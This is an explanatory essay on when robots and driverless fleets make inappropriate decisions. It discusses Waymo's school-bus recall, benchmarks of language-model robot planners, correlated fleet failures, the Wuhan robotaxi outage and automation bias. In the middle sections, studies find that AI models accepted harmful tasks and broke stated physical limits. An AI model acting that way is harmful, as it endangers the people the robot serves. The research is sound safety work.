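The first event Waymo later linked to the behaviour occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating why their cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October a company committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and all 3,067 affected systems had it by 17 November. Waymo's safety board did not decide on the formal recall until 2 December, after looking at, among other things, how often human drivers pass school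 buses illegally.

The number of incidents depends on who counted them. Waymo reported 12 citations related to the behaviour, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 passes, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* reports that a local official had mentioned a 20th citation by 1 December, and that Atlanta's schools knew of at least six passes there. These figures do not contradict each other, because Waymo counted only citations it had connected with this defect, whereas a school district has no reason to care which part of the software was to blame. In one incident, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, a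 student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road when the car drove past.

The update did not end the violations. Austin's schools complained that five of their 19 incidents came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured them about software updates. Some of those cars may have been running the old release, because the correction did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November. The old release cannot explain the incident of 1 December, which happened after the correction had reached every car. The district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). CBT News reports that Waymo refused.

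Two more incidents followed on 12 and 14 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that the car in the 12 January incident stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. This incident shows that correcting one cause of illegal passing left at least one other in place. It does not show that the correction failed, since the car did not put courtesy first.

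Waymo reported a similar ranking error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It said some of its cars had driven into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

### Situations nobody trained or tested for

Failing to recognise a construction zone is a different problem from ranking it too low. A learned program produces an output for any camera image, including images unlike any in its training data. For example, a delivery robot may have learned to prefer smooth, flat, empty pavement. If workers pour new concrete and forget the barrier, the robot may rate the wet concrete as the best surface on the street because it has all these qualities.

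The robot might not ask its operator either, because it must first detect its own uncertainty. In the terms of ISO 21448, wet concrete was an unknown hazardous situation until the first robot sank into it. Engineers can now add it to their tests.

Recognizing a hazard may not be enough for a robot to avoid it. The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the flood and still drove into it. Outsiders also have difficulty establishing whether a situation was absent from training, because companies rarely publish their training data. An engineer who calls a failure "unforeseeable" may mean only that the team did not foresee it.

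### Instructions that a robot should refuse

A robot can also understand an instruction perfectly and be wrong to carry it out. Suppose a resident is sitting in a chair by the window, and a carer tells a household robot to put her wheelchair in the corner. Without it, the resident cannot leave her chair. The carer is allowed to give the robot orders, but not this one unless the resident has agreed, so the robot needs limits set by someone other than the person instructing it.

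This problem has become more pressing because engineers now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to direct robots. The model receives an instruction in ordinary words, usually with camera images, and works out a sequence of steps. Other software turns each step into movement. Such a robot can accept almost any request a person can phrase, so nobody can write a separate rule for each one.

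Azeem and colleagues tested whether such models would refuse harmful tasks. They told four chatbots available in December 2023 that each controlled a robot that had arms, could talk to people, and received a description of what its cameras saw. They asked each chatbot to rate how acceptable and feasible it found 31 harmful tasks, along with ordinary ones such as making coffee. HuggingChat rated 10 of the harmful tasks acceptable, ChatGPT 8, Google's Gemini 3 and Microsoft's Copilot 1.

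All four chatbots accepted taking away a person's mobility aid. For other tasks, the wording made a large difference. Chatbots were more likely to reject "physical theft" than an instruction to collect people's credit cards, which describes the same act without naming it. The two most permissive chatbots, HuggingChat and ChatGPT, were also the two that never refused an ordinary task. When a company advertises a low refusal rate, its chatbot may therefore also be more willing to accept harmful tasks.

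Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it fails even once, and all four models did. This strict standard hides the difference between one failure and ten. They ran the test only once per condition, using text alone, with no robot carrying out the tasks. Their results do not describe the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer, but they show that a model can recognize a crime by name and still miss it when it is described as a list of steps.

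The same group tested two other models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, for discrimination. They gave each model unfinished sentences, such as one in which a security robot rates a person's risk level as low, medium or high, and measured how the probability of each ending changed with the person's nationality, religion, disability or other characteristics. Some robots choose their actions this way, taking the option the model rates most probable. Mistral 7B gave "high risk" a probability of at least 0.7 for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people. GPT-3.5 chose "low" as the level of trust a manufacturing robot should have in a blind or paralysed colleague.

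One can object that these sentences make the model judge a person with no other information about them, and that a careful builder would keep such characteristics out of the prompt. Azeem and colleagues answer that the characteristics can still enter the prompt through conversation or through software that guesses them from camera images. They describe the test as a simulation of what happens if builders allow this, and it is a fair test of that.

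Later tests put simulated robots in simulated homes. *SafeAgentBench* used 750 household tasks, and the robots refused only 5 to 10 per cent of the 450 hazardous ones, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). *AGENTSAFE* used 1,350 hazardous tasks and checked separately whether a model recognised the danger, planned around it and acted safely. Even models that were good at recognising hazards almost never refused, according to the same survey. In a third test, *IS-Bench*, prompting models to reason about safety made them safer but left more tasks unfinished. All three tests date from 2024 or 2025, and simulated kitchens are much simpler than real ones.

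People can also deliberately manipulate robots that language models direct into doing harm, as researchers have shown on robots already on sale.

### Google DeepMind's tests of physical judgement

A household robot must refuse criminal requests, but it will more often need to know rules such as not giving a hot cup to a toddler. There are too many of these rules for anyone to list. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, call the ability to follow them "semantic safety".

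In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built ASIMOV, a test of whether a model can judge if an instruction is undesirable in a given scene. Because they could not safely stage scenes such as children next to malfunctioning robots, they started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices and had an image generator add a danger, such as a chainsaw on the table. They drew other scenarios from reports of real injuries at about 100 American hospitals. They then compared the model's answers with labels that people had voted on.

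The researchers also tried giving the models a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that the model reads before it answers. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the best-known example, but a robot that followed his rule against injuring a human being would have to refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The researchers therefore used a language model to generate situations in which a rule gave the wrong result and then to amend the rule. Such amendments raised one constitution's agreement with the human labels from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, and the best constitution in the study reached 84.3 per cent.

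The model and the human voters still disagreed on roughly one judgement in six. The more useful result may be that people can read, argue about and edit the rules, which they cannot do with the numbers inside a trained model. A constitution is a kind of control that sets limits in advance, and it works only if the model follows it.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with a second version, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 text scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images that each come with a physical limit. In one example, the robot can lift up to 10 kilograms with each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms, and must not lift anything heavier. The model must then point to the objects the robot may lift.

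GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were among the strongest models at the time. They correctly chose the most likely of four kinds of injury in a written scenario 92.3 per cent of the time on average. When models were asked how a particular action would change the danger, the top score fell to 74 per cent. When given images, the models broke the stated limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. In one example, the limit prohibited gripping an object where it would swing loose, and all three of these models chose an unsafe place to grip.

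These scores come from different kinds of question, so the gap between 92 per cent and the rest does not show a decline in a single ability. But it is a good reason not to trust a robot just because it can explain safety well in conversation. Jindal and colleagues also found that smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones, and that all models did better when they had longer to reason. Robots often need the smaller models, and a robot about to drop a pan of hot oil has no time for long reasoning.

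### Results from 2026

On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans and supervises a robot's steps. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it beats its predecessor and other leading models at following physical safety limits and noticing people nearby. It can halt a humanoid when someone comes close and resume work once the area is clear. In a test of finding the exact moment of an important event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was right 91.3 per cent of the time and missed the moment by 0.96 seconds on average. An error of that size matters much more when a person's hand is near a closing gripper than when a robot is pouring coffee.

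The company has also made its tests more realistic. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's movement software, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The earlier versions mostly tested a model's answers to set questions, so a model could do well on them even if it failed to ask for help when it should.

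Google built the model, the test and much of the material in the earlier tests, so independent results would be stronger evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, forbids customers from using the model in safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. Despite the progress on the benchmarks, Google evidently does not trust the model where a mistake could kill someone.

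Outside Google, *LEASH* (2026) introduced a broader test called RoboRisk in November, along with a layer of safety checks that engineers can add to almost any robot directed by a language model. The planner and all three checks use the same safety policy, which makes the policy easy to inspect and update. But if its writers forgot to prohibit blocking a fire door, all three checks would probably let a robot put boxes in front of one.

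### Whether "inappropriate" just means "disliked afterwards"

A sceptic could say that people call a robot's decision inappropriate only in hindsight, because someone was hurt, even though the robot did what engineers built it to do. Psychologists have good evidence for this suspicion. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people rated the same medical decision as worse when they learned that the patient had died.

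The school-bus case does not fit the sceptic's account. Texas law already prohibited passing a stopped school bus when Waymo's cars did so, and they broke it even though no collision followed. Anyone could have identified the violation from a written description of the software before any car ran it. Similarly, a robot that lifts 25 kilograms when its instructions set a limit of 20 has exceeded the limit, even if nobody is hurt and the owner is delighted with the tidy room.

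How the cars compare with human drivers does not affect whether they should pass a school bus. NTSB found that the Waymo car was one of six vehicles that passed the Austin bus on 12 January. Waymo's chief safety officer told Axios that the company's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If that figure is right, it is relevant to whether the cars make the roads safer overall.

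When no law or stated limit applies, people can agree on a standard beforehand. Jindal and colleagues had five people judge each text scenario before any robot acted on it. But they discarded the scenarios on which the judges disagreed too much, so the scores measure only how well a model handles clear cases.

Some cases will remain contested. Azeem and colleagues give the example of a robot sent to hand over a photograph and say that everything will be safe if the recipient pays 200 dollars. In an office this sounds like blackmail, but at an art sale it may just secure a purchase. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend one constitution for every robot, partly because a factory may want its robots to freeze whenever a person is near, while a hospital needs robots that keep working around people. Standards can differ between buildings, provided that somebody sets them before the robot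 starts work.

When no law, limit or agreement covers a situation, investigators can judge the robot's decision without revealing its outcome, a precaution taken from Baron and Hershey's experiment. They can show the people with authority over the robot only the information it had at the time and ask whether they would have allowed the decision. If nearly all of them say no, a sceptic can't attribute the judgment to hindsight. If they are divided, "inappropriate" is too strong a word, and the owners still need to write a rule for that situation.

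## How one error is repeated across many robots

A standard set beforehand can settle whether one robot made an inappropriate decision. In a fleet, thousands of other robots may be about to make the same decision for the same reason. The worry about such repeated errors rests on three premises:

1. The robots share something that can make them err, such as a flaw in their software.
2. Many of them meet the situation that triggers the error.
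3. They act before people can correct them.

If all three are true, the harm grows with the size of the fleet. Suppose the delivery robot, which mistakes wet concrete for good pavement, encounters wet concrete about once every ten years, and its maker needs 60 days to notice and correct the fault. The owner of one robot would have less than a 2 per cent chance of losing it in that time, while a company with 4,000 of them should expect to lose about 66.

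The expected number of errors is the number of robots multiplied by how often each one encounters the trigger, how likely it is to err when it does, and how long the fault takes to correct. The argument therefore fails if the trigger exists on only one street, or if the operator can fix the fault within minutes.

A group of 4,000 human couriers also makes more mistakes than one courier does, so robots are not special in making more errors as their numbers grow. They differ because robots with a shared flaw can all err on the same evening, or one after another until somebody removes the cause. Human couriers mostly err for separate reasons, so one courier's mistake is little help in predicting what the next will do.

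### What thousands of robots can have in common

Shared software is the most obvious cause of repeated errors, as in Waymo's school-bus recall. The citations still came in one at a time, because the flaw matters only when a car meets a stopped bus.

Programs written by different companies can make the same error if they are trained on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows how this happens with rare cases. Suppose one street scene in 100,000 contains a person crawling across the road. A training set of 100,000 scenes then has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such person. If it contains none, every model trained on it may miss people who crawl, however accurate the model is otherwise. Tripling the number of scenes cuts the chance to 5 per cent.

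Companies that share neither programs nor data can still suffer the same error if they buy from the same supplier. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Robot makers that buy the same sensor, map or language model depend on its supplier in a similar way. A network problem can also stop many robots at once. In August 2023 about ten driverless taxis run by Cruise blocked streets in San Francisco, and the company blamed a music festival for overloading the mobile network.

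Security flaws differ from other errors because an attacker chooses when to exploit them. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several humanoid and four-legged robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company. The robots had the same built-in encryption keys, so a method that worked on one worked on the others, and a hijacked robot could attack nearby robots by radio. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary study of AI agents in finance by two Federal Reserve economists, add that a uniform fleet attracts attackers. An attacker gains more when a flaw affects more machines, but finding it may take no more effort.

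Finally, robots that share only their surroundings can still make the same error. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights for everyone and halted many of Waymo's cars. A sudden frost could mislead robots from rival makers on the same morning, as well as many human drivers.

### The spread of errors among 4,000 robots

Each robot in a fleet of N can be scored 1 if it errs on a given day and 0 if it does not. If each errs with probability p, its score has an average of p and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of p(1 − p). The expected number of errors across the fleet is Np, even if the robots share a cause of error, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked.

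The spread of the total does depend on the links. Let r be the correlation between any two robots. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Each robot paired with each other robot adds r × p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, and there are N(N − 1) such pairings. Together with the N separate variances, this gives:

variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

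The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the average in numbers of robots. For p = 0.001 it comes out as follows:

| Correlation r | Average errors, 4,000 robots | Standard deviation, 4,000 robots | Standard deviation, 8,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 13 | 25 |
| 1 | 4 | 126 | 253 |

If errors are uncorrelated, the fleet has between zero and eight on nearly every day, and the operator can plan for them. If they are perfectly correlated, the fleet has none on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 4,000 robots err on the remaining day. Both fleets average four errors a day, so readers could not tell them apart from a report that gave only the average.

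Even a correlation of 0.01 between robots' errors matters in a fleet of 4,000. If one robot errs, the chance that another given robot errs on the same day rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Across the fleet, this makes the variance in the daily number of errors 41 times as large as it would be if errors were uncorrelated.

The last column shows why a larger fleet offers little protection when errors are correlated. Insurers rely on many small, separate risks averaging out. Without correlation, doubling the fleet raises the standard deviation by only about 40 per cent, but with a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation almost doubles. Nagaraj and Lee similarly find that AI agents built on one model share an exposure that adding more agents does not dilute. Their figures are illustrative, but the basic point follows from the formula above.

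### The beta-factor model

The formula gives the width of the spread but not its shape. Finding the shape requires a model of how the shared cause works. Reliability engineers have used a simple one, the beta-factor model, since Karl Fleming proposed it for nuclear power stations in 1975.

Suppose a reactor has two identical emergency pumps, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million attempts. Fleming divided each pump's failures into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that disable every identical pump at once, such as a flood in the room or the same mistake in maintenance. The rest strike one pump at a time. If each pump fails with probability Q, then approximately:

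probability that both fail = [(1 − β)Q]² + βQ

With β = 0.1, this probability is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what it would be without shared causes. Adding a third identical pump hardly helps, because βQ stays the same. Engineers estimate β from past failures or from checklists of factors such as whether the same people maintain all the units. Values between 1 and 10 per cent are common.

A fleet of 4,000 robots with p = 0.001 and β = 0.01 has a correlation of about 0.01 between robots, which gives the standard deviation of 13 in the table. It has about four errors on nearly every day, but on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years, every robot errs. A second fleet is spread evenly over four cities, with a correlation of 0.04 between robots in the same city and none between robots in different cities. Its average correlation and standard deviation are about the same as the first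 fleet's, but local weather might cause dozens of errors in one city on a single day every few months. The operator of the first fleet could learn almost nothing about its worst day from several quiet years.

In the model, a shared cause disables every unit. This assumption is reasonable for two pumps in one room but crude for robots spread across a continent, and later models allow for causes that disable only some units. The largest robotaxi stoppage reported in China affected only part of the fleet.

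### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

That evening, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a bulletin early the next morning, summarised in HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, police said that multiple cars had been unable to move and that the preliminary finding was a system failure. They added that the passengers had got out safely, nobody was injured and the investigation was continuing.

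In that account, the bulletin gave no number of cars. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* attributes "more than 100" to the police statement, but The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* attributes "at least 100" to a traffic officer speaking in a video. Carscoops (2026) later estimated around 200. Reports also disagree about the size of Apollo Go's fleet in the city. Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives about 400 cars, while Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, gives more than 1,000. The share that stopped could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth to half.

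Lu Guanggu, a passenger during the outage, told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that his car stopped on an elevated ring road and that a trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. Customer service didn't answer his calls. Wang also mentions videos of other vehicles running into the back of stopped taxis.

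The cause remains disputed. An automated message in Lu's car cited a "network issue", and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication with Baidu's central system was more likely than a failure of the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud and followed a built-in rule to stop where they were. HK01 reports that people in the industry suggested an automatic safety check had halted the cars, which would fit a lost connection.

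In a rival account, from an unnamed source cited by Carscoops, Baidu's engineers caused the stoppage by sending the cars a command to stop at once and collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, presents the same story as a preliminary finding of the investigation and says a final report was due by the end of May. Apollo Go resumed limited service in outer districts in August. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

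Both accounts describe a cause shared across the fleet, but they point to different weaknesses. If the connection failed, each car followed a rule that may be sensible for one taxi on a quiet street but is dangerous for a hundred on fast roads. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. If engineers sent the command, the cars correctly obeyed a mistaken order. A channel that lets an operator halt a whole fleet in an emergency can also carry a mistaken order to every car. Chinese regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi permits for a time afterwards, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

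### Scharre on weapons that keep firing

The Wuhan taxis could do only limited damage because they only stopped. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, considered machines that might shoot because of an error. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he proposed assessing a weapon by how much damage it could do before a human could correct it.

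If a person has to approve each attack, a faulty weapon can be stopped after its first mistake. An autonomous weapon could go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition or someone regained control. The harm would depend on its ammunition, its rate of fire, the area it could reach and how quickly its commanders noticed. Scharre's greater fear was that every weapon of that type would have the same flaw, so that many would fail in the same way at once.

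His evidence includes two shootings by the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can recommend targets to its crew or fire automatically. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base when a Patriot battery classified it as a radar-homing missile. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the classification and fired, and both airmen died. On 2 April another Patriot unit reacted to a ballistic missile that did not exist and shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

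The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that some 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition flights gave the system millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable error was likely to occur somewhere.

The Patriot cases are good evidence that people may not correct a machine in time, even with a trained crew beside it. They are weaker evidence that a whole arsenal could fail together, since the shootings happened days apart and in different circumstances. People also shoot at their own side without a computer's advice, as in 1994, when two American fighter pilots misidentified two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people. Scharre reasonably infers from shared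 software that identical weapons could fail simultaneously, but the Patriot's record does not show how probable that is.

### Whether different programs fail on different cases

Engineers can try to reduce the danger of one shared program by using several. They can put two programs in each robot and have one check the other, or give different programs to different parts of the fleet. Both methods work only to the extent that the programs fail in different situations.

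In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million test cases. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six never failed. Yet two or more programs failed on the same test case 1,255 times, far more often than independent failures would produce. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

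The explanation is that some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts a model by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee to express this for a program that makes errors and a second one that should catch them. For each situation, let b be the probability that the first program errs and t the probability that the second misses the error. The average probability that an error gets past both is then:

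average of (b × t) = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if both programs do badly in the same situations. Suppose a robot has two separately written programs for detecting people, and each misses a person once in 1,000 times in clear weather and once in 10 in fog. Fog covers 1 per cent of the robot's working time, so each program misses about 2 people in 1,000 overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person about 4 times in a million. They actually do so about 101 times in a million, which is 25 times as often. The second program is still well worth having, because the robot misses people about a twentieth as often as it would with only one.

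Programs written by AI may have more in common than programs written by students. Ghanem reports that two preprints from 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write software by themselves, and found substantial shared failure. He plausibly attributes this to models learning similar habits, including similar mistakes, from much the same public code. A model that tends to make a certain mistake may also tend to overlook it when checking someone else's work. Hiring a second vendor does not guarantee independence if both vendors' models learned from the same code.

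Training the same kind of model again may or may not help, depending on the source of the error. Cohen and colleagues distinguish between errors that come from random choices during training and errors that come from gaps in the data. They prove that, for learning methods with a certain kind of stability, training several models on the same data can make it much less likely that they all fail together because of those random choices. But if the data include no one crawling across a road, retraining on the same data won't add that example.

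Ghanem cites work by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showing that programs built in deliberately different ways can, in principle, fail together even less often than independent ones. A robot with both a camera and a radar has some of this protection, because fog that blinds the camera leaves the radar mostly unaffected. A handwritten rule that stops the robot whenever anything is within a metre does not depend on training data.

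Dividing the fleet between two programs makes mass failures smaller but about twice as frequent. Take the extreme case where all 4,000 robots err together, and give half of them a second, equally reliable program that fails on different days. A mass failure now usually involves 2,000 robots instead of 4,000. The average stays at four errors, but the standard deviation falls from 126 to 89. The operator also has to test and maintain two programs, and if this makes each of them worse, the average rises.

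### The debate on everyone using one algorithm

Economists and philosophers have debated similar questions about hiring and lending, where they use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for everyone using the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that using the same algorithm everywhere can do harm even without a sudden shared failure. In their model, firms rank the same applicants and hire in turn. An accurate shared algorithm may be the best choice for each firm. But when the second firm uses the same ranking as the first, it adds no new information about the remaining applicants. Human evaluators who are less accurate but independent of each other can then produce better hires overall. Robot operators could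 likewise each sensibly buy the best available software and together end up with a worse set of robots than if they had bought a mixture.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer need not wrong an applicant, since she can go elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same algorithm, the same arbitrary feature can exclude her everywhere. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to the decisions.

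In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) dispute the objection about exclusion, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people remain jobless whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, because the runner-up at one firm can be the next firm's first choice. Using different algorithms changes only which ten people miss out. They also think a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and remove, because the results depend on one ranking.

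Hedden and Raghavan's reply works for hiring because the number of jobs is fixed, but the number of robot errors is not. Suppose a driverless taxi's software fails to recognise some wheelchair users as people waiting for a ride. Being passed by one taxi does not improve such a passenger's chance with the next, and if it runs the same software, it will probably drive past her too. Hedden and Raghavan accept that variety in hiring software would help if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, but object that this assumes extra jobs. The same assumption is reasonable for taxis, because a company can offer one more ride. Creel and Hellman's worry therefore applies better to robots than to the job market.

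Two of Hedden and Raghavan's other points do apply to robots. A fault in one shared program is easier to investigate than the combined effects of twenty programs. They also show that an "ensemble", a single system that combines many different algorithms, can do at least as well as the same algorithms used separately, although they doubt that using one is always practical. A robot that consults several detectors before it moves is a small ensemble. How much safer this makes it depends on whether the detectors fail in the same conditions, such as fog.

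### Fewer crashes than human drivers

A critic of the argument can accept every calculation so far and still prefer the uniform fleet, because if it makes far fewer errors, people are safer even when those errors are correlated. On this view, an operator who made its software more varied and caused more crashes as a result would be letting more people die just to spread the crashes more evenly.

The evidence on driverless taxis favours the critic. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities, using data up to January 2025. The cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 85 per cent fewer with suspected serious injuries.

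All the researchers worked for Waymo, although a scientific journal reviewed and published their work. An earlier study by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) used insurance claims, which do not depend on what police choose to record. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human drivers. This study was not independent either, because its researchers came from Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurance company that supplied the human data.

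Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding (2024) matched crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles that happened in similar conditions. Automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were about five times as high at dawn or dusk and about twice as high in turns. The data mixed driverless cars with cars that only assist a driver, and the study sampled crashes instead of miles driven, so its results are weak evidence about Waymo's overall crash rate. They do suggest that a fleet with a low average crash rate can still be weak in particular conditions. A weakness at dusk would affect every car in a city's fleet within the same hour.

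None of these studies shows whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. American drivers are involved in about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so one would expect fewer than one death in the 56.7 million miles that Kusano and colleagues examined, which is too short a record for a comparison. The record also contains few of the rare events that could affect thousands of cars at once, and the software has changed since.

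How much the correlation matters depends on how harm adds up. Most crashes hurt only the people involved, so 40 crashes on one day do about as much harm as 40 on separate days. For such crashes the average crash rate is the right measure, and a fleet with far fewer crashes is better even if its errors are closely linked. Blocked roads can do more harm when they happen together. Traffic can get around one stopped taxi, but 40 on the same ring road can hold up every ambulance that uses it.

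For illustration, suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of errors in a day. If 4,000 human drivers each err with probability 0.005, independently of each other, they average 20 errors a day. If 4,000 robots err a fifth as often, they average four. With a correlation of 0.01 between the robots' errors, the robots still do less than half as much harm on average as the humans. They do about the same harm at a correlation of 0.025, and 38 times as much at a correlation of 1. Real drivers also share causes of error, such as ice and public holidays, so the robots would break even at a higher correlation.

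The critic is therefore right about ordinary crashes, provided that independent studies confirm the low rates. The concern about mass stoppages, attacks or weapons remains, because many simultaneous errors can do much more harm than the same errors on separate days.

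## When human supervisors can intervene in time

A hundred taxis that stop in the road together do little harm if somebody gets them moving within a minute, and much more if they stand there for an hour. Before a person can help a robot, she has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. All of this has to fit into the time available:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm

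Suppose a delivery robot is rolling at 1.5 metres per second towards wet concrete 12 metres away, so its operator has 8 seconds to stop it. She takes 3 seconds to see the alert on her screen, 4 to recognise the concrete and 1 to choose "stop". The command and the brakes take another second, so the robot rolls into the concrete.

The robot could instead stop and then ask for help. This removes the deadline for the supervisor to respond, unless the robot has stopped somewhere it can't safely wait, such as in front of an ambulance, and has to be moved quickly.

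### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people find automated industrial plants and aircraft hard to supervise. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

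A human operator is badly placed to monitor an automated process or take it over. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An operator who seldom controls the process by hand also loses the skill, and when she takes over, she needs time to work out what the process is doing. She usually has to take over because something abnormal has happened, so she needs more skill than usual. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster or better than she does, she cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

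Bainbridge recommended helping supervisors with better alarms and displays, and with regular practice by hand or on a simulator. She noted the irony that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Some of these problems do not affect the staff who help driverless taxis. They answer questions throughout a shift, so they get plenty of practice and do not spend hours watching a screen while nothing happens. But each question may come from a different car in a different city, so they have to understand every scene from scratch.

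### Automation bias

Even an alert, skilled supervisor may trust the machine too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without weighing it against other information. The supervisor may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow incorrect advice from the system.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999 with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. Some of the students had a computer aid that prompted them when a gauge needed attention. The gauges were always right, but the aid was only usually right. Students without the aid responded to 97 per cent of the events that mattered. Students with the aid responded to only 59 per cent when it failed to prompt them. When it gave advice that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about two-thirds of the time.

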